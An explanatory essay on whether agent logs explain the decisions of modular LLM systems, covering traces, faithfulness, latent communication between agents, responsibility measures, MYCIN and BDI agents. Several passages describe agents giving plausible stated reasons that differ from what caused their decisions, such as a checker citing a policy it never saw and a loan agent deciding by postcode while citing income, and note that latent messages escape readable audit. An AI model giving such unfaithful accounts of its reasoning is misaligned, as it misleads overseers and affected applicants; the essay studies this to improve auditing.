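# Agent logs as explanations: what per-agent records show about the decisions of modular AI systems

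## Modular agent systems, their logs, and what counts as an explanation

A modular agent system is software in which several components, each with its own role, produce one output together. Most of these components are agents, which are programs that send text to a large language model, read the reply, and then either pass it on or use it to operate a tool such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Developers choose this design for work that has distinct parts, so that one agent can look things up, another can do calculations, and another can review the result. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DeepRare, which proposes diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. In DeepRare, a central language model directs a group of specialised agents, which together use more than 40 tools.

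Each agent can leave a log of what it received, what it wrote and which tools it called. Logs are mostly ordinary language that anyone can read, unlike the billions of numbers inside a language model. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's system turned down a loan could therefore hope to open the logs, find the agent responsible and read its reasons. Whether the logs explain the decision depends on what they contain and on what the auditor means by an explanation.

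### How a run unfolds

The orchestrator is the component that decides which agent acts next and what that agent can read. In some systems it is a language model with its own prompt, and in others it is an ordinary program. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how such systems fail, describes the orchestrator's job as assigning tasks to the other agents and aggregating their results.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) formalise the cycle in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Let hₜ₋₁ be the system's context before step t, meaning everything that has accumulated in the run so far. The system picks an agent by applying a selection rule g to this context, a(t) = g(hₜ₋₁), and builds that agent's input from the same context with a second function φ, xₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁). The agent then produces an output, yₜ = π(xₜ), where its policy π is the combination of prompt, model and code that governs its behaviour.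 The system adds the step to its context, which becomes hₜ, and the cycle repeats.

An agent receives only the part of the context that the function φ selects for it, so two agents in the same run may work from quite different information. Real runs repeat this cycle many times. In the traces that Chen and colleagues collected, the assistant Magentic-One averaged 29.3 language-model calls per run, and another assistant, Captain-Agent, averaged 20.5.

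The record of a single step is a tuple of five fields:

oₜ = (xₜ, yₜ, a(t), step_idₜ, agent_idₜ)

The input xₜ is the complete text the agent received, so a reader can check whether it included the fact the agent needed. The output yₜ is what the agent wrote. When the agent used a tool, Chen and colleagues also record the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded, so that a reader can compare the agent's report with what the tool returned. The acting agent a(t) is the one the orchestrator chose at that step, and a reader can ask whether it was the right agent for the job. The step number gives the order of events, which mainly helps to rule out influences, since nothing in step 5 can have influenced step 3. The agent identity is a label that stays the same throughout the run, so a reader can gather everything one agent did, even when its turns are far apart.

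Chen and colleagues give an example of a six-step run in which agents plan a three-day visit to Walt Disney World for a first-time visitor. At step 5, the verifying agent is asked whether the plan is feasible "for a family", although the original question doesn't mention a family. Readers can see from the input field that this condition was added during the run. The system description at the start of the trace lists four agents, but only three of them act.

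A trace is the logs of all the agents in one run, joined in order. Separate logs can't always be joined this way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage lender with four agents, which assess credit, verify income, value the property and decide on the loan. Each agent writes to its own database, and each log meets the requirements for that agent. Yet nobody can reconstruct the loan decision, because nothing links one agent's output to the next agent's input. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between invocation-level logging, which captures single calls to a model or tool, and execution-level logging, which ties many events to one run. Engineers have long used distributed tracing to follow a request through the services of a cloud application. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), tracing agents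 means reconstructing a decision path, which may include prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and delegations.

Traces also differ in how much of each step they record. A full trace includes both what each agent received and what it wrote, while an output-only trace leaves out the inputs. Chen and colleagues' automated methods for finding the faulty agent did clearly worse without the inputs.

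### A refund request

A shop might handle refunds with four agents under an orchestrator. A retriever looks up the refund policy, a calculator works out the amount, a checker reviews it, and a writer answers the customer. A customer bought headphones for $120 and asks for the money back 20 days later. The current policy grants a full refund for 14 days and half the price from day 15 to day 30, so the right amount is $60. The shop's document store still contains last year's policy, which granted a full refund for 30 days. The table shows the trace without the orchestrator's steps.

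| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | The customer's message; an instruction to find the refund rule | Searches the document store, which returns last year's policy with its date. Passes on one sentence, without the date: "Full refund within 30 days." |
| 2 | Calculator | Price $120; 20 days since purchase; the retrieved sentence | "20 days is within 30. Refund: $120." |
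| 3 | Checker | The retrieved sentence; the calculator's result | "The amount agrees with our current policy. Approved." |
| 4 | Writer | The customer's message; the approved amount; the retrieved sentence | "We are refunding your $120 in full, as you wrote to us within 30 days." |

The shop pays out $60 too much, and every message after step 1 looks sensible. Without the input column, the run is harder to judge. The checker's output mentions the current policy, and someone reading an output-only trace cannot tell that the checker was never given that policy.

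### What a reader may ask of a trace

People who call for explanations of agents tend to ask for many things at once. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, want to know who broke the goal into parts and why a sub-task was replanned. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, ask why an agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy, carried a wrong value forward or failed to recover from an error. These questions need different kinds of evidence, so it helps to sort them into three groups.

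A complete trace shows what happened, and anyone can check it. In this case, the retriever opened last year's policy, the calculator compared 20 with 30, the checker approved the result, and the writer wrote the answer.

To work out which agent made the difference, the reader has to compare the actual run with one in which an agent acted otherwise. If the retriever had returned the policy in force, the calculator would presumably have arrived at $60. The checker also made a difference, because opening the document store would have led it to stop the payment, whatever the retriever did. The trace contains neither of these alternative runs, so the reader has to supply them by reasoning or by running the system again. Reasoning is nearly enough for sums this simple, but it is much less safe when 30 steps of free text separate the error from the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a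 survey of provenance in agent systems, found that existing systems often record sources and tool calls, but few connect those records to any tracking of influence.

Even if everyone agrees that the retriever was at fault, they may not know why it acted as it did. It may have taken the old policy because the search tool ranked it first, because the wording resembled the customer's message, or because its prompt had no instruction to check dates. Each of these causes calls for a different repair. The closest the log comes to identifying the cause is whatever the agent wrote about its own conduct. Many language models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. An agent may also justify itself afterwards, when a person or another agent asks. Here, "stated reason" covers both. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient"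 because they are self-reports and can diverge from what drove the behaviour.

Some logging designs are meant to record why an agent acted but store information about what happened. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, says that an audit trail must capture both, and lists recording the reasoning chain as one of its tasks. Its sample code for the pattern stores the time, the session, the function name, the phase of the call and the details of any error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log, among other things, the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A log can show that a passage was in the agent's input, but the claim that the passage influenced the decision is causal and needs further evidence.

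### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on explaining language models distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and a model's stated reasons can be plausible without being faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines an explanation as plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output.

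The checker's explanation in the refund case, "The amount agrees with our current policy," is plausible and is what a manager would hope to read, but it is not faithful. Suppose the checker approves any amount that follows arithmetically from the sentence it receives. The current policy was not in that input, so agreement with the policy could not have affected the approval.

The calculator shows the reverse. It wrote that 20 days is within 30 and that the refund is therefore $120. An employee who knows the 14-day rule will find this unconvincing and may suspect a malfunction. If the calculator did apply the 30-day rule exactly as it received it, its explanation is faithful, and the implausible part is what leads the employee to the error. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations language models give of themselves, notes that a model can explain a wrong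 answer faithfully, and regards the opposite case as more worrying. A convincing account of a wrong answer makes people less likely to notice that it is wrong.

Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies because nobody observes the true cause of a decision in a real system, whereas one can stipulate it in an invented example. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and their results can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem for this reason.

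The word also has related senses that are easy to confuse with this one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness of reasoning from faithfulness to the input, which means only that the output reflects what the user supplied. The writer's letter is faithful to its input because it correctly repeats the retrieved sentence and the approved amount.

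Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, use "faithful" in another sense. Their software turns a long trace into a structured report and a short narrative, which they call "trace-faithful" when the trace supports them. For each requirement of the task, the software records whether the agent acts as if the requirement were settled and whether the trace contains evidence for that. Evidence may be external, such as the result of a tool call, or internal, such as the agent's own reflections. This catches many problems, such as an agent that proceeds as if it had found something when no step in the trace shows the finding. But when the only evidence is the agent's own words, the software labels the requirement "self grounded" and counts it as a match between behaviour and evidence. A checker that wrote in its reasoning that the amount agreed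 with current policy would seem to qualify. An explanation can therefore be true to the record and still repeat a stated reason that was false. From here on, "faithful" on its own means true to the cause.

### The claim that modularity brings traceability

Many designers of modular systems believe that dividing a system into agents with readable records makes its decisions traceable. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, write that modular designs expose plans, decisions and memory states, and that these "improve explainability and make reasoning auditable". *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, a review of medical imaging, says that agents exchange messages in natural language, "making the reasoning process more transparent and interpretable". *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) presents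 a system that sends one prompt to several models and keeps all their answers. It says that explainability "emerges naturally from observable differences between models and preserved intermediate outputs".

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture with three modules. The first works out which kinds of action are morally permissible, the second chooses the most useful action among them, and the third blocks anything that breaks the rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues say that this turns an opaque decision function into "a transparent three-stage process" and "guarantees auditable interactions between components".

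These statements claim different things. Auditable interactions between components show what happened, and a good trace provides them almost by definition. Transparent reasoning would show why an agent acted, which is a much stronger claim. The essay *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) makes only the weaker claim when it argues that well-designed agentic systems may deserve more trust than a single opaque model because "they expose interfaces".

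Pehlke and Jansen take a position somewhere in between. They say they do not aim to make the language model's internal computation transparent, but they expect their process to expose "why a path was selected". Their evaluation does not settle whether it does. They ran one of their pipelines 100 times on a logistics case, and it matched the 26 factors in an analysis by human experts at an average rate of 55.5%. This rate measures how closely the pipeline's analysis resembles the experts' analysis, but the pipeline's factors could match the experts' and still have little to do with its final recommendation.

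DeepRare is one of the few systems whose developers explicitly tested traceability. Zhao and colleagues report 95.4% agreement between the system's reasoning chains and medical experts, and take this to confirm that the chains are valid and traceable. Ten physicians who specialise in rare diseases reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians assigned to each case. They judged whether each reference the system cited was reliable and directly relevant to the final diagnosis. The result is useful because it means a doctor who follows a citation will usually find a real and relevant source, but it does not establish that the source led the system to the diagnosis. For some of the references the physicians rejected, Zhao and colleagues explain that a wrong diagnosis caused the model to cite sources unrelated to the patient's true disease, so the diagnosis determined the choice of evidence.

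## What even a complete trace cannot settle: the formal arguments

If the only thing agent B received from agent A was a text message recorded in the trace, then A's internal computation could have influenced B only through that message. An auditor can therefore study B without knowing what A's model was computing.

The argument takes a few lines. Let s be A's hidden state, meaning all the internal numbers its model computed during the step, and let x be everything B received. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so let u stand for B's random draws. B's output is then y = π(x, u), where π is B's policy. As long as the draws have nothing to do with A's state,

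P(y | x, s) = P(π(x, u) = y | x, s) = P(π(x, u) = y | x) = P(y | x)

The first step replaces y with its definition. The next one drops s, because for a given x only u is uncertain, and s carries no information about u. If A's message m is the only part of x that varies from run to run, the equation also holds with m in place of x:

P(B's output | m, A's state) = P(B's output | m)

Statisticians say that m screens off A's state from B's output. In the refund case, the retriever left the old policy's date out of its message, so the date cannot have affected the calculator's sum, however the retriever's model processed it.

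The equation requires all of x, which is one reason full traces are more useful than output-only traces. In the refund case, the retriever and the writer both received the customer's message. An angry message might affect the retriever's hidden state and also make the writer more apologetic. An auditor who accounted only for the retriever's sentence would find that the retriever's hidden state predicts the writer's tone, even though the state had no effect on the tone. This link disappears once the auditor accounts for the writer's complete input.

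Logs often omit part of the input x. The retriever might save a note about this customer in a shared memory, and the checker might read it a week later in another run. An agent may edit a file that another agent's program loads. The framework that runs the agents may trim a long input or add a summary of earlier turns without logging either change. Zhu and colleagues note that interpretability tools do not show which memories agents wrote, retrieved or ignored. The equation still holds for the true input in these cases, so developers can restore the auditor's conclusion by logging memory reads, file versions and the final text that reached the model.

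The policy π must also stay the same. If both agents run on one provider's model and the provider replaces it midway through the week, A's state reveals which version was running, so it helps predict B without having influenced B.

### When agents exchange vectors instead of text

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). The model stores numbers derived from these hidden states in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and uses them to produce later tokens. When agent A sends text to agent B, B's model processes the words from scratch and, according to *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, discards A's internal representations entirely.

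Some researchers now build agents that send each other internal numbers instead of text, which is called latent communication. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works in which agents transmit token embeddings (the numbers a model first assigns to each token), hidden states or KV caches. A token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Liu cautions that a larger payload does not necessarily hold more useful information.

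Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present LatentMAS in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. Only the last agent in this system writes text. Each earlier agent feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input, for up to 80 steps, instead of choosing a word. It then passes the KV caches of all its layers to the next agent, which prepends them to its own. The next agent can use these caches without the corresponding text because, as *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains, a model generates new tokens from its accumulated keys and values. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models and text-based systems, with 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) converts caches so that different models can exchange them, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends only one layer's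 cache.

A trace of a LatentMAS run therefore contains only the question and the final answer, with no readable messages in between. A developer could log the caches, and the screening-off equation would then hold with the cache in place of m. The auditor would know that A influenced B only through the cache, but not what the numbers in it meant.

Better results after a handoff do not show what the message meant, either. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the message at the point where it enters the receiver and kept everything else the same. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model with about 4 billion parameters gained 15 percentage points from the latent message. It still gained 8.33 points when the message came from a different problem, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on information about the problem at hand. On easier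 school mathematics, the net effect was only −1 point, which combined a loss of 6.17 points from receiving any such message with a gain of 5.17 from receiving the right one.

Attempts to read latent messages have had mixed results. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), changing one private fact known to the sender shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 points, so the fact did reach the receiver. A classifier trained to distinguish the altered messages from the originals could barely do so, although a purpose-built method did better. For settings that need strict auditing, Liu recommends a hybrid in which the agent also sends a short readable statement, bound to the latent payload so that neither can change without the other. Liu also cites evidence that checking only the text can miss a tampered cache.

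### Two reasons that fit every record

Screening off concerns what happens after A has written its message, and it leaves open why A wrote it. Suppose a lender has logged 100 decisions by an agent that assesses loan applications. Each log contains the applicant's income, postcode and the decision. The agent declined all 40 applicants with low incomes, who all live in the south of the city. It approved the other 60, who have higher incomes and live in the north. One hypothesis is that the agent decides by income, and another is that it decides by postcode.

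| Applicants | Logged cases | Decision if the agent uses income | Decision if the agent uses postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, south | 40, all declined | Decline | Decline |
| Higher income, north | 60, all approved | Approve | Approve |
| Low income, north | None | Decline | Approve |
| Higher income, south | None | Approve | Decline |

Both hypotheses fit all 100 records. By Bayes' rule, an auditor should multiply the initial odds between them by the ratio

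P(records | income) / P(records | postcode) = 1 / 1 = 1

Someone who initially thought income was three times as likely as postcode to be the rule should still think so after seeing the cases, and 10,000 more of the same kind would not change that. A rule that declines anyone with either feature also fits, as does one that declines only applicants with both. The difference matters to the lender because the rules would not all treat the next low-income applicant from the north the same way.

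The agent's chain of thought might contain the sentence "Income is below the required level." This sentence favours the income hypothesis only to the extent that an agent using the postcode would be less likely to write it. If the prompt requires financial grounds for every refusal, the agent may be equally likely to write the sentence in either case, and the ratio would again be 1. A case from the two empty rows would help. The lender could wait for one or create it by re-running an application with a different postcode.

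Examining the model's internals would add evidence, but it might not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Many different parts of the network could each compute XOR alone, and each of these parts had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also perfectly passed a causal test, in which the researchers changed a step of the algorithm and the matching neurons, then compared the outputs.

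These rival explanations give the same output for every input and differ only about what happens inside, whereas the lender's income and postcode rules give different decisions for some actual applicants. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response to their finding, which is to require only that an explanation support prediction and control. That would satisfy most lenders, but the 100 logs do not meet even this standard, because they do not predict what happens in the empty rows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in large models, researchers who find one mechanism behind a behaviour often cannot tell whether it is sufficient or one of several that produce the behaviour jointly.

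### Dividing responsibility among agents

An auditor can know exactly how each agent would have affected the outcome and still be unable to say how much each one mattered. Suppose three agents review invoices, and the orchestrator pays whenever at least two approve. All three approve a fraudulent invoice.

The but-for test counts an agent as a cause if changing that agent's action alone would have changed the outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes cases where this test is a problem because no agent can change the outcome by switching its own action. If three reviewers approve a payment and two approvals are enough, the money would still have gone out had any one of them refused. Each reviewer therefore scores 0, although the payment went out because of their approvals.

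In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern deal with this by allowing other facts to change first. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. With the three reviewers, one other approval must become a refusal. The vote is then 2–1 and either remaining approval is decisive, so each reviewer's degree is 1/2.

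The Shapley value comes from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation. Picture the reviewers approving one after another in random order, with anyone who has not yet had a turn counting as a refusal. The credit goes to the reviewer whose approval triggers the payment, which is always the second. There are six possible orders, and each reviewer comes second in two of them, so each receives 1/3. In general, for n agents, agent i receives

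φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all groups S that exclude i, and v(S) is the result when only the members of S contribute. Here v is 1 for groups of two or more and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf index has the same form but weights all groups equally. Each reviewer is decisive in two of the four possible combinations of the others' votes, which gives 1/2.

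| Measure | Each reviewer | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | Whether this agent alone could have prevented the payment |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 3/2 | How close this agent was to being decisive |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | This agent's share of the whole outcome |
| Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 3/2 | How often this agent is decisive across all combinations |

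All of these figures follow from the same complete record, and choosing among them means choosing which properties matter. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a theorem that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the total loss, treats equal contributors equally, and makes an agent's blame depend only on its marginal contributions, rising or falling with them. Under the Shapley value, however, an agent that improves its behaviour while the others stay the same can receive more blame. The Banzhaf index can assign more blame than there is loss. The paper proposes a new method that avoids both faults but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

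Another objection, from Zhu and colleagues, is that Shapley values make little sense for agents that depend on one another, as in a pipeline, because one cannot evaluate a group that lacks an essential member. A refund calculator, for example, has nothing to work on without a retriever. Triantafyllou and colleagues' formulation avoids this problem by replacing agents' behaviour with the best available behaviour instead of removing the agents. In the refund case, suppose that only the retriever and the checker could have prevented the $60 overpayment, and that either could have done so alone. Correcting either one first saves $60, and then correcting the other saves nothing more. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it is $30 for each agent. The but-for approach, which assigned no blame in the three-reviewer example, assigns the full $60 to each agent here, a total of $120 for a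 $60 loss.

The result also depends on how the auditor models the mechanism. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only the two throws, both are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's throw is the only cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that even this figure depends on which alternative situations the model allows. If an orchestrator pays as soon as two approvals arrive, the third reviewer's approval, like Billy's throw, comes too late to be a cause. That payment rule is in the orchestrator's code, not in the reviewers' own logs.

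Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A full trace helps with this distinction because it shows what information each agent received. The refund calculator's input, for instance, contained no sign that the policy was old.

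### From explained components to an explained system

Zhu and colleagues deny that explaining each part of a modular system explains the whole, though designers who expect traceability from modularity often assume it does. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025), for example, says that step-by-step explanations give experts an understanding of each component and "therefore the whole process". Zhu and colleagues object that explanations of different components come in forms that can't be compared, such as highlighted pixels and lists of actions. An error may also cause a visible failure only several steps later, after it has constrained everything in between. And busy systems handle many requests at once, leaving an investigator with thousands of component explanations and no clear way to pick out the relevant ones.

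The last problem is mostly bookkeeping, and consistent run identifiers solve much of it. The delay between error and failure is a better reason, but it shows only that an investigator must follow the connections between the parts. Anyone who knew each component's complete input–output rule and how the components connect could in principle compute what the system does. The argument holds only if some property of the parts fails to carry over to the whole, or if working out the combined behaviour is too hard in practice.

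*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that a system's components can each give coherent probabilities that are incoherent when combined. For example, one component estimates a 0.6 probability that the Republican wins an election and another estimates 0.6 for the Democrat, for a total of 1.2. In another example, four specialist agents each estimated the chance that their own sector would produce the largest US AI startup flotation of 2026, and their estimates added up to 2.50. Kotawala proves that, if a system takes each answer from the component responsible for it, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no logical constraints link the questions of different components. In tests on 1,876 groups of related questions with four language models, the share of incoherent combinations ranged from 33% to 94%.

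The theorem is about coherence rather than explanation, but it has a direct lesson for auditing. Someone who checked the specialists' logs one at a time would find nothing wrong. A reader of the joined trace could find the error by adding up the numbers, provided they knew that only one sector can win.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to explain the decisions of ensembles, in which several models vote on the same input. It counts a model as interpretable if a computer can find explanations of its decisions efficiently. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. For a refused loan, income and existing debt would be a sufficient reason if no change to the other features, such as age or postcode, could reverse the refusal.

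Checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy for a single decision tree or a single linear model, which compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For ensembles of either kind, the check is coNP-complete, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The problem remains hard even when the size of each member is constant.

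Two linear models are enough to make the problem hard. The proof relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least the target, and another whether it is at most the target. Each test is simple, but a sum passes both only if it equals the target, and finding numbers with that sum is hard.

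Other results in the same work count against the general argument. If the number of decision trees is fixed, four of the five types of explanation that Bassan and colleagues examined become computable in polynomial time. Explaining one neural network is already as hard, in this sense, as explaining an ensemble of them, because a computer can efficiently merge the ensemble into a single network.

Because agents run on neural networks, these results suggest that even a single agent is hard to explain, before it is connected to any others. In systems made of very simple modules, such as two scorecards whose verdicts the system combines, the parts can be easy to explain when the whole is not, as Zhu and colleagues expect. The comparison with agents is limited because Bassan and colleagues analyse worst cases and models that vote side by side, whereas agents mostly work in sequence.

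### Whether a convincing rationale counts as an explanation

Logs contain a lot of prose, but it may not fill these gaps. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes a related argument about language models that account for people's decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, producing a believable rationale for it, and explaining it. Accurate predictions are evidence that a system can predict decisions, and believable text is evidence that it can produce rationales. Together they do not show that it can explain decisions, because it could predict choices from surface patterns and then attach a well-written rationale.

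The same reasoning extends to agents that explain their own decisions. One component of the lender's system might refuse applicants by postcode while another writes explanations that cite income. The system's 100 records would look just like those of a system that did decide by income. Wang would therefore ask the lender to state precisely what the explanation is about, find evidence that a system inventing its reasons would fail to match, and claim no more than that evidence covers. Here the claim could be that income rather than postcode determines this agent's decisions on personal loans, and low-income applicants from the north would test it. Wang's argument does not depend on direct measurements of how often models' stated reasons are false.

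A reason given to a refused applicant is useful only if it correctly identifies what caused the refusal. If the agent uses postcodes, an applicant from the south who raises their income because of the stated reason will be refused again. This counts against the reply that explanations exist to help people, so a reason that an applicant can use is good enough. Another reply is that human loan officers also rationalise. Wang accepts this, citing experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. Psychologists responded by treating such reports as data that needed checking, and Wang asks for the same treatment of the agent's stated reasons.

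A better reply for modular systems is that a rationale can be a cause of the decision. Suppose the assessing agent sends only its written reason to a deciding agent, which receives nothing else about the applicant. The screening-off argument then implies that the assessment can affect the decision only through that text. If changing the text changes the decision, the text is a cause of the refusal, regardless of how the assessing agent came to write it. Wang's standard allows credit for this limited claim, which covers the deciding agent's step but not the assessing agent's. If the assessing agent wrote about income because of the applicant's postcode, the refusal still resulted from the postcode.

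## Systems in which the recorded steps produce the decision

Some systems reach their decisions by carrying out steps that people can read. A log of those steps records what caused the decision, so the stated reason is the real one. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s, and some developers of modular systems now use a component of this kind to make the decision.

### Rule traces in MYCIN

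MYCIN was a Stanford program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules that its developers had worked out with physicians, and most conclusions carried a certainty factor, a number indicating their strength. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could reach that goal, then tried to establish whether their conditions held by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

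*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (a revised version of a 1977 paper), describes the log of this process, called the history tree. Each node holds a goal and the questions or rules that MYCIN tried for that goal. If a rule failed, the node shows which condition was false.

Doctors could query the tree by typing WHY or HOW. In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints Rule 37 and lists three conditions it has already established, including that the organism is rod-shaped. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the rule that uses this family to identify the organism. When the doctor asks how MYCIN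 established the result of the gram stain, a laboratory test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

These explanations are faithful because the program translates the same rules it executed into English. Clancey found them much less useful when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact. It could correctly cite the rule as its reason for avoiding tetracycline, though a doctor wondering whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception would need to know that the harm is to the teeth.

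The certainty factors also hid reasons. According to Clancey, a factor in a causal rule generally mixed the strength of the evidence for a diagnosis with the importance of considering that diagnosis when choosing treatment. MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions either. The rule writers had deliberately arranged some conditions so that the program established meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but they had not recorded this strategy. The rules themselves were in the order in which people had typed them. If MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because of that typing order, there was no medical reason that the trace could have recorded.

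Clancey (1993) revised his view of what was missing in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. He says that the project had treated a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale, one of any number of arguments that people might give for or against a rule as circumstances change. On either view, the justification is part of the history of how people wrote the rules, and the program did not use it when it ran. Even a perfect log of the run would not contain it unless someone had stored it beside the rule.

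### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents, store what they take to be true (beliefs), what they are to achieve (desires or goals) and the plans they have adopted (intentions). Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define a plan as a triple

π = (τ, γ, β)

where τ is the event that triggers the plan, γ is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and β is a sequence of actions and sub-plans. When an event matches τ and the current beliefs satisfy γ, the agent adopts the plan. Suppose a user asks a kitchen robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. The stored condition explains this, since the robot cannot open the dishwasher while holding cups.

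Developers typically keep a log of all of an agent's past mental states and actions, according to the review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020). When someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals from that log.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives such an algorithm. It uses the sequence of actions and a tree that shows how each goal breaks down into sub-goals and actions. In the paper's example, an agent can get coffee from the kitchen, from the office of a colleague called Ann, or from a shop. It fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available, and the agent had money for the shop, but Ann was out. To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the algorithm collects three kinds of factor:

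- It moves up the tree from the action to find the goal, which was to get kitchen coffee.
- It gathers the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives: the agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office.
- It lists preferences over options that were open but not taken, which here means its own card over the colleague's and kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

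If the user asks why the agent took its own card instead of the colleague's, the algorithm drops everything the two options have in common. Only two of the six factors remain, namely that the agent had its own card and preferred it. (Winikoff also tested such answers on people, with mixed results.)

The agent used the beliefs and goals in this explanation, but it may not have used the preferences. In the basic version, the algorithm infers them from the choice. Because the shop was possible and the agent chose the kitchen, the algorithm infers that the agent valued the kitchen more. It would give the same explanation for a program that picked at random between the available options. Winikoff has a separate type of node for options that the agent considers in a fixed order, and notes that developers can add explicit values to the tree. The accuracy of the explanation then depends on how closely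 the tree matches the program.

### Routing everything through one agent

A BDI agent can base its explanations only on the information it receives. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, therefore propose routing all of a robot's information through a "Central Executive", which consists of a BDI agent that makes the high-level decisions and an Explainer that stores the information needed for explanations. Other components may communicate directly, provided the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. This would capture some of the information missing from ordinary logs.

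The paper's example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The Explainer has the sensor reading, the belief the agent formed from it and the resulting change of plan, so it can explain the detour to an operator who asks about it.

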